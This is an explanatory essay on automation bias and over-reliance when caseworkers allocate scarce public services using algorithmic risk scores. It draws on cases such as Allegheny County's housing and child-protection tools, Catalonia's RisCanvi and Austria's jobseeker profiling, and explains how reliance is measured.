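# Automation bias in algorithm-assisted resource allocation, and what disclosing a model's limitations does about it

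## Algorithmic estimates and the people who allocate by them

Public agencies often have fewer places in a service than people who qualify for it. A labour inspectorate cannot visit every workplace, a police force cannot protect everyone who reports a threat, and an employment office has a fixed number of counselling hours. In many agencies, the practitioner who rations these services now works with an algorithmic estimate. This is a number, band or ranking that a statistical or machine-learning model produces about a case, such as a risk score for a family or a forecast of demand in a district. The practitioner may be a caseworker, a police officer, an employment counsellor or a planner.

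Housing is a typical case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, more than 2,000 homeless households went through the county's risk assessment in 2019 and about 800 units became available, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Since August 2020, the county has used a model to help rank such households. The running example here is a simpler, invented office with 1,000 registered households, 100 places to allocate, and a model that gives each household a need score from 0 to 100.

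### From records to a decision

The office starts with its files on past applicants, which cover records such as earlier shelter stays, hospital visits and benefit claims. For people who applied some years ago, it also knows some of what happened to them afterwards. A modelling team picks an outcome to predict, such as a return to a shelter within twelve months, and fits a model to the patterns in the old files that were associated with it. The office then runs the model on the files of today's 1,000 households.

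*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes predicting a future event from two other kinds of automation: software that applies a rule officials have already written, and models that imitate past human judgements. The housing office could have used either of these instead, by awarding fixed points for each child or by training a model on its caseworkers' old decisions. The need score in the example is a prediction, so it can turn out to be wrong even when the software works as its makers intended.

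The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes the county's current model, which draws on 18,008 past assessments and combines four predictions about the next twelve months: a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency-room visits, and further homelessness. Homelessness makes up half the score, which runs from 1 to 10, and the other three predictions make up a sixth each. Among people who scored 10, 58% used a shelter or had contact with street outreach within a year, compared with 32% of the whole group, so even the top score indicates a raised chance, not a certainty. The practitioner sees little of this calculation. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar tool in a US county, where a worker asks a few screening questions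 and presses a button, and the software fetches the records and returns the score.

The invented office can turn scores into decisions by ranking its households and giving places to the top 100. If the hundredth household scores 72, the cut-off is 72. Alternatively, it can group scores into bands, as Kentucky's courts did with a bail formula reproduced in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Twelve questions gave a defendant up to 24 points, and judges learned only whether the total was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). The bands hid the difference between a 6 and a 13 but made defendants who scored 13 and 14 look like different kinds of defendant.

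Suppose one family in the example scores 68 and ranks about 140th. In the interview, its caseworker learns that the cousin they have been staying with wants them out by Friday, which isn't recorded in any file. This is private information, meaning anything relevant that the practitioner knows and the model does not use. The caseworker can leave the family where the score puts it or make an override, a decision that departs from what the estimate recommends. Because there are only 100 places, the override means that a household above the cut-off loses its place, and the caseworker may never have met that household.

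### Information, default or rule

How an office presents a score affects how much discretion the caseworker has. The office can show the 68 as information and leave the decision to the caseworker. It can turn the score into a default, so that "no place" stands unless the caseworker changes it. Or it can make the ranking a rule that the caseworker may break only with a supervisor's permission. McKay describes a similar spectrum by the economist Alex Albright, which runs from no algorithm to a rule that dictates the outcome.

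Adding a recommended default to a prediction can change decisions even when the prediction stays the same. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The predictions did not change, yet lenient decisions rose by half for defendants just under the high-risk cut-off. Albright's explanation, as McKay reports it, is that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model based on the same idea, in which decision-makers face a penalty for departing from a recommendation, whatever it reveals about the case. A caseworker in that position may follow a score without believing it, and explaining the score's weaknesses would not remove the motive for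 doing so.

Actual systems can be hard to place on the spectrum. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a human coordinator makes the referral, and staff can call a case conference when the score does not fit what a person has told them. In this respect, the score seems to serve as information. However, *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) points out that strict eligibility rules limit how far staff can move anyone on the waiting list, and that decision-makers in bail or child-protection screening have considerably more discretion. Staff can also run a questionnaire that yields a second score. The county uses the higher of the two, so the questionnaire can move a person up the list but not down.

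### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without weighing available information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. For example, an office's files merge two people with the same name, producing a score of 90, and the caseworker allocates a place even though the interview revealed the mix-up. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a household with little information on file scores 20 and nobody looks at it again.

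People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to discount an algorithm's output even when it is the better guide. Agencies want appropriate reliance from their staff, which means following the estimate when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Researchers measure over-reliance as the share of wrong estimates that practitioners follow, and under-reliance as the share of right estimates that they reject. Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance, but a caseworker who weighs everything carefully and still follows a wrong estimate has also over-relied on it, without showing the bias.

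The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, as flight computers were taking over fuel planning, navigation and fault detection, the researchers Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how crews used them. With colleagues, they had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. They defined these errors as ones that arise when people use the computer's prompts as a shortcut instead of carefully looking for information and thinking it through.

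In *Automation*, the final report to NASA on a four-year programme, Skitka showed that an aid can both prevent errors and cause them. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, and half of the students had a monitoring aid. The aid gave correct prompts on 88 events, no prompt on six and a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their gauges contradicted the aid and they knew the gauges were always accurate. Overall, the aided students still did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84, because they gained about eleven on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the other twelve. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, so the size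 of the effect is a poor guide to how an experienced caseworker would perform. But an aid for caseworkers can also cause new errors and still be worth having.

Public administration researchers later took up the idea of automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for it in three Dutch experiments and found no evidence of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a risk to human autonomy and defines it as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, which is close to the definition in the cockpit studies. The report cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. It adds that the strength of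 the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. However, the report covers general-purpose AI such as chatbots, which is quite different from the need scores that caseworkers use.

### Why allocation differs from diagnosis

Some of the starkest evidence of automation bias comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers could calculate these figures because every mammogram already had a correct rating when the radiologists read it.

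The housing office cannot check the family's score of 68 against a known answer. The score predicts what will happen over the coming year if the family is not housed, so if the office houses them, it cannot observe that outcome. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services faced this problem when it updated its score. Housing lowers the risk of the outcomes it wanted to predict, so a model trained on everyone could have learned to associate signs of high risk with good outcomes. The department therefore trained the model only on assessments that had not led to housing, and gave extra weight to those that most resembled the ones that had.

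When the office turns a family away, it also never learns what a place would have done for them, and it learns how they fared without one only if some record shows it. Allegheny could follow hospital and emergency-room outcomes only for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which left out about a quarter of its assessments. In criminal justice, the missing outcomes are those of the people detained, because a court can observe new offences only among the people it releases. *Man and machine*, a 2026 study of judicial decisions, calls this the "selective label" problem. Lenders have it as well, since they can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

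Reducing the risk of harm is only one of the office's aims. *Man and machine* (2026) describes an "omitted payoff" problem, in which a decision serves purposes beyond the outcome the model predicts. A judge passing sentence, for instance, also considers retribution and deterrence. Allegheny's score does not predict domestic violence, and the county sends people fleeing it to specialised programmes. The county also gives priority to veterans, families with children and people who have been homeless for a long time. A caseworker who places a family ahead of a higher-scoring one may therefore be correcting the model's mistake or pursuing an aim the model leaves out, and the office's statistics do not distinguish between the two.

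Even an accurate prediction may not settle who should get housing, because the household in the greatest danger may not be the one that housing would help most. Wang and colleagues argue that good predictions need not lead to good decisions, and give this as one reason developers should have to justify such systems before anyone uses them. Allegheny's earlier score predicted hospital stays, jail bookings and emergency visits. When the county checked it against later homelessness, it ranked a person who became homeless again above one who did not only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The county therefore added a homelessness prediction. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the benefits of better prediction with those of screening more people, and concludes that prediction is not always the most important part of the system.

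A caseworker therefore has few chances to learn from experience when to distrust the score, since there is no equivalent of the biopsy result that a radiologist can look up. A natural proposal is for the office to explain the model's limits in advance. It could state the margin of error, the range around an estimate that should contain the true value with a stated probability. It could offer feature transparency, which means telling users which variables the model uses, and so which it leaves out. Or it could describe the kinds of cases in which the model has failed before.

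The cockpit programme had already tried something similar, with mixed results. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still obeyed most of the wrong ones. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka explained omission and commission errors to one group and told them how to avoid both. That group obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed as many events the aid failed to flag as the other students did. Putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction had no effect. Other students read scenarios that showed the computer's advice and the gauge readings side by side, with the reliability of each, and they showed no general preference for the computer.

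The training experiment counted errors of omission and commission. It did not report whether students who heard the warning also began to reject correct instructions, which matters just as much to an agency allocating places. Suppose a similar warning leads the housing office's caseworkers to override 50 more scores. If most of those scores were wrong, the warning has helped. If the caseworkers have only become more suspicious of every score, they will also override accurate ones, and some households in real need will lose their places. The experiment therefore does not show whether knowing a model's limits helps people judge when to rely on it or only makes them rely on it less.

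## What an estimate leaves out and how far it can be wrong

Some of a model's limits come from decisions its developers made before fitting it, such as which outcome to predict. Others come from gaps in the records, changes since training, or chance. The source matters because caseworkers can correct only some of the resulting errors, for example with a phone call.

### Where the errors come from

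Allegheny County, which scores homeless households for housing, also runs an older model for child protection. That model's documentation shows most of the ways an estimate can go wrong. Screeners at the county's hotline decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. Since 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20.

The screeners want to know whether a child is in danger, but much harm to children is never recorded. The developers therefore chose a proxy outcome, an event the county does record, to stand in for harm. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), this event is removal from home by a judge's order within two years of the report. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page for the general public, instead describes the score as the likelihood of harm within two years. Harm and removal are different,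 because neglect can go on without a court hearing of it, and a removal depends on the judgement of caseworkers and judges as well as on what happened to the child.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' account of the tool's second version, compared scores with hospital records. The odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. The ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for other children, so the score seems to track injury less closely among Black children. As a check, the developers also looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause, and found no strong link overall. Among non-Black children, though, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report, so part of the association with injuries may reflect something other than abuse.

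The tool itself can also affect a proxy. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by researchers for the American Civil Liberties Union, points to a feedback loop in which the score influences which families the county investigates, and investigations can lead to removals. A high score may therefore help cause the removal it predicted.

Missing and outdated inputs are a more mundane problem. When a record is missing, the Allegheny tool sets the variable to zero, although the developers added a marker to show the gap for many kinds of variable. The jail variables count only time in the county's own jail, so a parent who served a sentence elsewhere can look the same as one who has never been in jail. Inputs can also be wrong, and a technical fault made the tool's first version miscalculate some scores.

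RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate who will reoffend, can rely on outdated information. Staff are supposed to reassess each prisoner every six months, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found longer gaps for most prisoners. The last assessment typically took place six to nine months before release, so the estimate leaves out any course the prisoner finished after that.

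Sampling error arises because a model learns from a limited number of past cases, and a different set would have produced slightly different weights. Vaithianathan and colleagues estimate that a case that ended in removal would score higher than one that did not about 76% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.8% to 77.1%. That interval describes the tool's average performance over thousands of cases. The uncertainty about any one family is far wider, and a screener who hears "76%, give or take one" could easily confuse the two. The developers also found that their figure for the first version had been too high because some siblings were split between the training and test data.

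The world keeps changing after a model is trained, which statisticians call drift. The second version of Allegheny's tool left out most of the behavioural-health variables because diagnosis definitions had changed and new records no longer matched the old ones. According to the ACLU audit, the tool was still ranking families in 2021 against reports from 2010 to 2014. In Catalonia, 44% of the people released between 2010 and 2014 returned to prison for a new offence within five years, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. A model trained only on the earlier group would tend to overestimate reoffending in the later one. More diligent updating would not entirely solve this, because establishing that someone has not reoffended takes five years.

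Finally, developers often have to choose among models that are about equally accurate. Vaithianathan and colleagues tried three methods whose accuracy differed by half a percentage point. Each flagged roughly a quarter of reports as high-risk, but they did not all flag the same families. The team sensibly chose the one that was easier to run and debug, but this meant that whether some families were flagged depended on a choice made for reasons unrelated to them.

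The number of people affected by such a choice varies. Singh and Castillo generated 78 similarly accurate models for the Catalan data and found that two picked at random agreed about a given prisoner 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of prisoners, and the disagreements were mostly about people close to the cut-off. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a hospital programme with too few places for the patients who qualified. The models agreed about 95% of the time, but between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients, depending on how the researchers generated the models, got no place under any of them. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about a person, since they may all make the same mistake.

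Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. The idea suits decisions about punishment, but it would not help the housing office much, because giving every doubtful household its most favourable score does not create more places.

### What calibration promises

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Of the cases it gives a 30% chance, about 30% should have the outcome, and the same should hold at every other level. An agency can test this on past cases, and if the model passes, staff can take its percentages at face value as statements about groups of similar cases.

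Many tools do not display a probability. The Allegheny score is a rank, and a 20 means that a child was in the top 5% for predicted risk. About 55% of the cases that scored 20 in the developers' test data ended in removal within two years. Someone who reads 20 out of 20 as near-certainty, or "top 5%" as a 95% chance, will greatly overestimate the chance of removal. The score may also belong to a different child from the one in the report, because screeners see the highest score of any child in the family, or a label that depends on it. In an example from the ACLU audit, a five-year-old alleged victim scores 5 and a fifteen-year-old sibling scores 18, so the whole family counts as high-risk under the county's rules.

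A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless for deciding who goes first. If 5% of all households return to a shelter, a model that gives every household a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that two calibrated models can give conflicting predictions about the same person. It argues that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply information about performance for specific individuals, and proposes retraining the model in different ways to see whose predictions change. A model can also be well calibrated overall but not within every group. Vaithianathan and colleagues suspected that their tool scored non-Black children slightly too high compared with Black children.

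### Ignorance and chance

Statisticians divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, so more cases, better variables or newer records would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself. Two families in identical circumstances can fare differently over a year because only one family's boiler breaks down, and no amount of past data will show which family that will be.

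Whether an error counts as chance depends on what information the model can use. In the housing example, the cousin's Friday deadline would seem like chance if the model used only administrative files, but the caseworker knows about it in advance. This is why private information is valuable, and an agency that describes all of its model's remaining error as chance would discourage staff from looking for such information.

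It is hard to establish how much of the uncertainty is chance. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a growing body of research suggesting that many aspects of people's lives may be hard to predict by any method. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, a model using data on 274,515 jobseekers in Germany explained only 15% of the variation in how long they stayed out of work. A simple decision tree, small enough to print on one sheet of paper, did almost as well. A follow-up, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), found that nearly all the useful information in the German records came from people's past dealings with the employment agency.

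More data of the same sort seems unlikely to improve these predictions much. The other 85% is not necessarily chance, because interviews or questionnaires might pick up things that the files miss, and the researchers had none to test. An office can measure its model's typical error, but it can't easily tell how much of that error a good conversation with the household would remove.

### Two households near the cut-off

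Suppose the invented housing office sets its cut-off at 70, so a household that scores 72 gets a place and one that scores 68 does not. Suppose also that each household's true need equals its score plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the two errors are independent. The 95% margin of error is then about 16 points either way, so the first household's true need probably lies between 56 and 88, and the second's between 52 and 84.

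To find the chance that the higher scorer is really needier, the office has to look at the difference between them. The expected difference is 4 points. Its standard deviation combines both errors:

√(8² + 8²) = √128 ≈ 11.3

The expected difference is therefore 4 ÷ 11.3 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations above zero. In a normal distribution, about 64% of values lie above a point that far below the average, so the household with 72 has about a 64% chance of being truly needier, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The scores would have to be almost 19 points apart for the office to be 95% sure.

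This gives a caseworker a rough idea of how much evidence should justify an override. A probability of 64% means odds of less than two to one. If the caseworker learns a fact about the household scored 68 that is twice as likely to be true if that household is the needier of the two, then that household is now more likely to be the needier one. With scores of 90 and 50, the same fact should not change the decision.

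The result depends on the errors being independent. If both households used a hospital whose records never reached the office, the model would probably underestimate both, and much of the error would cancel out when the office compared them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the probability rises from 64% to 69%.

### When 89% accuracy is worse than doing nothing

A different problem appears when an agency looks for something rare. Suppose that 500 people in a caseload of 10,000 are at risk, and a model flags 70% of them and 10% of everyone else.

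| | Truly at risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 950 | 1,300 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 8,550 | 8,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 350 + 8,550 = 8,900 people, so the agency can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 89%. But only 350 of its 1,300 flags (27%) are correct. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 9,500 people, an accuracy of 95%, but would miss every person the agency wants to find.

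The model is still useful, because 27% of the people it flags are at risk, compared with 5% of everyone and under 2% of those it does not flag. A flag is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a case, but not enough to decide it. The 27% depends on how common the problem is. If 2,000 of the 10,000 people were at risk, a model with the same error rates would flag 2,200 people, and 64% of those flags would be right. An agency therefore cannot assume that a figure from another town applies to its own.

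The Catalan prison tool, RisCanvi, comes close to this example. It correctly predicted the outcome for 71.5% of the people released in 2019. Since 29% of them reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 71%. RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who reoffended. Singh and Castillo's proposed replacement has almost the same accuracy, 71.2%, but misses only 31%. However, it wrongly flags 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 5% for RisCanvi. A prison service that published only accuracy would make these two very different tools look interchangeable. The share of flags that are right and the share of at-risk people missed are much more informative than accuracy, however users respond to them.

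### Risk and benefit

The households at highest risk can differ from those a place would help most, even when the estimates are exact. Suppose one household has an 80% chance of returning to a shelter without a place and a 70% chance with one, because its main problem is an untreated illness. Another has a 50% chance without a place and a 10% chance with one. A risk score ranks the first household higher, but a place would reduce the second household's risk by four times as much. The office may still prefer the first because it is worse off, but that is a value judgment that can't be settled by the score.

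Austria's public employment service uses a profiling model to sort jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding work. Those with less than a 25% chance of six months' unsubsidised work in the next two years go into the low group, those with good short-term prospects into the high group, and everyone else into the middle. The service planned to concentrate its expensive programmes on the middle group. It assumed that people with high prospects would find jobs anyway and that people with low prospects were too far from the labour market to gain much.

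Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025) tested that reasoning in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*. They reconstructed the groups for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before profiling could have affected who received which support. They matched each programme participant with up to four similar people who had not joined, and compared the shares in unsubsidised jobs three years later. The table shows participants' gain in percentage points.

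| Programme | Low prospects | Medium prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Training from the service's own contractors | +2.3 | +4.5 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | +6.5 | +5.7 |
| Temporary jobs in public and non-profit bodies | +5.6 | +4.4 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with all similar unemployed people | +23.9 | +18.3 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with people who found an unsubsidised job | 0.0 | +1.0 |

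Wage subsidies have two rows because nobody knows how many subsidised workers would have found a job without the subsidy. The first row assumes that none would have and the second that all would have, so the true effect should lie between them. Only the contractors' training clearly favoured the middle group. Eppel and colleagues conclude that the planned shift would not make the service more efficient and that the service should keep its focus on the most disadvantaged.

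Matching can only account for differences that appear in the records, though these included fifteen years of employment history. The gaps for course subsidies and temporary jobs are also not large compared with their standard errors. *Algorithmic Profiling*, which appears to be a later version of the study, makes a more cautious claim that fits the numbers better. It reports no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low prospects. That is still enough to undermine the policy, which depended on their working less well. When the first version appeared in January 2025, the service had not introduced the system because of a data protection dispute. A court still had to decide whether the calculated chances would largely determine what caseworkers did.

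Swiss data support the same conclusion. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, simulated policies using records of about 100,000 unemployed people. Withholding programmes from those at the highest risk was no more efficient than giving them priority. Assigning people by their predicted outcomes under each programme worked better than using risk scores. Caseworkers also cannot be relied on to make better assignments by instinct. Eppel and colleagues cite an earlier Swiss study in which caseworkers' assignments led to about the same employment rates as random ones would have.

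The German unemployment study also compared the benefits of better predictions and more places. An office with room for 10% of jobseekers would reach 28% of those who would be out of work for more than a year, and one with room for 25% would reach 56%. To reach three-quarters of this group, an office would need room for about 40% of all jobseekers, although the group made up only about 15% of them. Leaving costs aside, adding places generally reached more at-risk people than an equal increase in the model's explanatory power. However, the study measured only how many at-risk people the office reached, not whether the help worked.

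*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) criticises anti-poverty programmes for paying out money as if each household's predicted income were its true income. Allowing for the uncertainty in those predictions could let programmes target the same budget better without collecting new data. In the paper's simulations, two models that predicted household consumption about equally well produced allocations of very different quality, so an agency should test the whole procedure and not just the model.

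The case for better data depends on what an agency is trying to achieve. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a cash-transfer programme with survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. When they counted how many poor households received money, a small increase in the number of recipients did far more good than a small increase in the number of households surveyed. When they weighted payments more heavily the poorer the recipient was, the result reversed, and the best plan was to spend much of the initial budget on surveys.

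## How over-reliance is measured

The agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the model's recommendation, is the easiest figure for an agency to collect because it requires only a log of scores and decisions. A high rate on its own is weak evidence of automation bias.

Suppose a model recommends yes or no in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them. Practitioners override it 50 times, so the agreement rate is 95%. Those overrides may have corrected all 50 errors. But if practitioners overrode at random, only two or three overrides would correct an error, and the other 47 or 48 would turn a right decision into a wrong one. The table compares these two scenarios with a third, in which 20 of the 50 overrides correct an error.

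| | Catches every error | Catches some | Overrides at random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 50 | 0 | 30 | 47.5 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 950 | 0 | 30 | 47.5 |
| Over-reliance | 0% | 60% | 95% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Right decisions | 100% | 94% | 90.5% |

Over-reliance is the probability that a person follows the model when it is wrong, P(follow | wrong), and under-reliance is the probability that they reject it when it is right, P(reject | right). Staff in the middle office are far better than chance at finding errors, but they do slightly worse than the model would alone.

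Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that if a model is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. They also show that the agreement rate is informative when people override the model more than twice as often as it errs, because they are then bound to do worse than the model alone. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, this happens when they override more than 10% of its recommendations.

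The over-reliance rate can also mislead, because following a wrong recommendation is sometimes reasonable. If the model is right 95% of the time, a caseworker who knows nothing about a case except the recommendation should follow it every time, and will have an over-reliance rate of 100%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise the usual definition because it treats all cases of following a wrong recommendation alike, whether the person's own judgement was about as likely to be right as the model's or much more likely.

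### Before and after advice

Some practitioners who follow a wrong recommendation would have made the same mistake without it. To tell whether the advice caused the mistake, many experiments ask people for a decision, show them the advice and then let them revise their decision. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, researchers cannot infer reliance when the first decision already matches the advice, so they look at cases where the two differ.

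The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. If caseworkers disagree with the model in 60 cases and switch in 24, the rate is 40%. Like the agreement rate, it doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones. Suppose the model was right in 40 of the 60 cases. If the caseworkers switched in 20 of those, they accepted right advice 50% of the time. They made the other 4 switches in the 20 cases where the model was wrong, so they resisted wrong advice 80% of the time.

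Whether people appear to over-rely on AI can depend on whether researchers count all cases or only those where the person and the AI disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When the AI contradicted their own judgement, people appeared to resist its advice rather than defer to it, accepting correct advice only 34% of the time and rejecting wrong advice 80% of the time.

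The AI was wrong in about 23% of cases, and people independently made the same mistake in nearly half of those. Assuming nobody abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer in roughly 55% of the cases where it was wrong, and rejected its right answer in only about 18% of the cases where it was right. An agency that counts on its staff to catch the model's errors needs the 55% figure, while a researcher studying how often people abandon a correct decision because of advice needs the 20% figure.

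Researchers have not settled on one definition. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten judged reliance by final decisions in all cases, while another ten focused on disagreements. The review's formula for over-reliance divides harmful switches by all disagreements, including those where the advice was right. In the example with 60 disagreements, that gives 4 out of 60, or 7%, whereas counting only the disagreements where the advice was wrong gives 4 out of 20, or 20%. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which denominator each one uses.

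For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a caseworker rates a family's need at 80 because the family will lose its room on Friday, sees the model's score of 68, and settles on 74. The weight of advice is (74 − 80) ÷ (68 − 80) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the caseworker ignored the score, and 1 means the caseworker adopted it. The 0.5 does not show whether changing the rating was wise, and the caseworker had information the model lacked. The measure can also give extreme values when the two initial estimates are close. Someone who moves from 67 to 70 after seeing a score of 68 has a weight of 3.

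Both the switch rate and the weight of advice require an initial judgement, which an office won't have if staff see the score from the start. Asking for this judgement may also change behaviour, because people can anchor on their first answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first judgement and 20 used lay people or crowd workers, so most of these measurements come from conditions quite unlike a caseworker's.

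### Following more and choosing better

If a model is usually right, people can become more accurate by following it more often, even blindly. When there are two options and the model is right 75% of the time, someone who follows a random 60% of its recommendations and chooses the other option in the rest will be right 55% of the time. Following a random 80% raises this to 65%, although the person is no better at telling good advice from bad.

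Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI output. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a person corrects and F the share of right outputs that the person mistakenly changes. Then:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

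Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. d′ measures how well a person distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones, and it is zero for someone who overrides both equally often. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the person is to override. For the middle office in the table, H is 40% and F is 3.2%, so d′ is about 1.6 and c is about 1.1.

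The best criterion for overriding the model depends on how often the model errs and how bad each kind of mistake is. If the model is right 95% of the time, and accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as overriding a correct one, a caseworker should override only on evidence that is at least 19 times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right. If accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as bad, the evidence need only be about twice as likely. On this view, over-reliance means requiring stronger evidence to override than the model's error rate and the harm from each mistake justify.

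*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why the distinction matters. In its experiment, 240 adults who had experience buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from an AI system that was right about 75% of them. The system assessed the photographs and the technical specifications separately, then gave an overall verdict based on both. One group saw only the overall verdict, while the other groups also saw the separate verdicts, written explanations, or both. The researchers expected the separate verdicts to help, because a conflict between them could prompt people to look more closely.

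The group that saw everything made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the group that saw only the overall verdict. The first group followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). These percentages give a d′ of 0.38 against 0.31, almost no difference, and a criterion of 0.56 against 0.31. The fuller display mainly made people more willing to agree. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

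That comparison combines the effects of the separate verdicts and the explanations. Averaged over people with and without explanations, the separate verdicts raised adherence to right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered correct overrides from 41.9% to 35.8%. The change came from listings where the photograph and specification verdicts agreed. On those, correct overrides fell from 37.5% to 25%, even though the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed. Showing the separate verdicts made no difference when they conflicted. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model. Car buyers who got no feedback are a poor guide to the size of the effect among caseworkers, but an agency that tracked only accuracy would have missed the fall in correct overrides.

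Guo and colleagues make a similar separation by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They calculate how well this decision-maker would do, first with free choice and then if required to follow the AI as often as the participants did. The difference is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. Any remaining shortfall in the participants' performance comes from following it in the wrong cases.

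The researchers applied this method to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help. The participants followed the AI too often, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so simply persuading them to trust it less would not have helped much.

### What an agency cannot observe

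Experimenters can choose cases with known answers, but an agency's decisions determine which outcomes it sees. Suppose the housing office's model recommends places for 100 households. Caseworkers house 80 of them and give the other 20 places to lower-scoring households. A year later, the office finds that only five of the 20 households it turned away have returned to a shelter, so those overrides look reasonable. But it cannot tell how many of the 80 would have managed without a place, so it cannot count the wrong recommendations its caseworkers followed, which it needs to calculate over-reliance.

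The office also cannot assume that the 80 resemble the 20, because caseworkers may have picked the 20 using private information. It has a better chance of finding omission errors, since a low-scoring household it left without a place may appear in shelter records.

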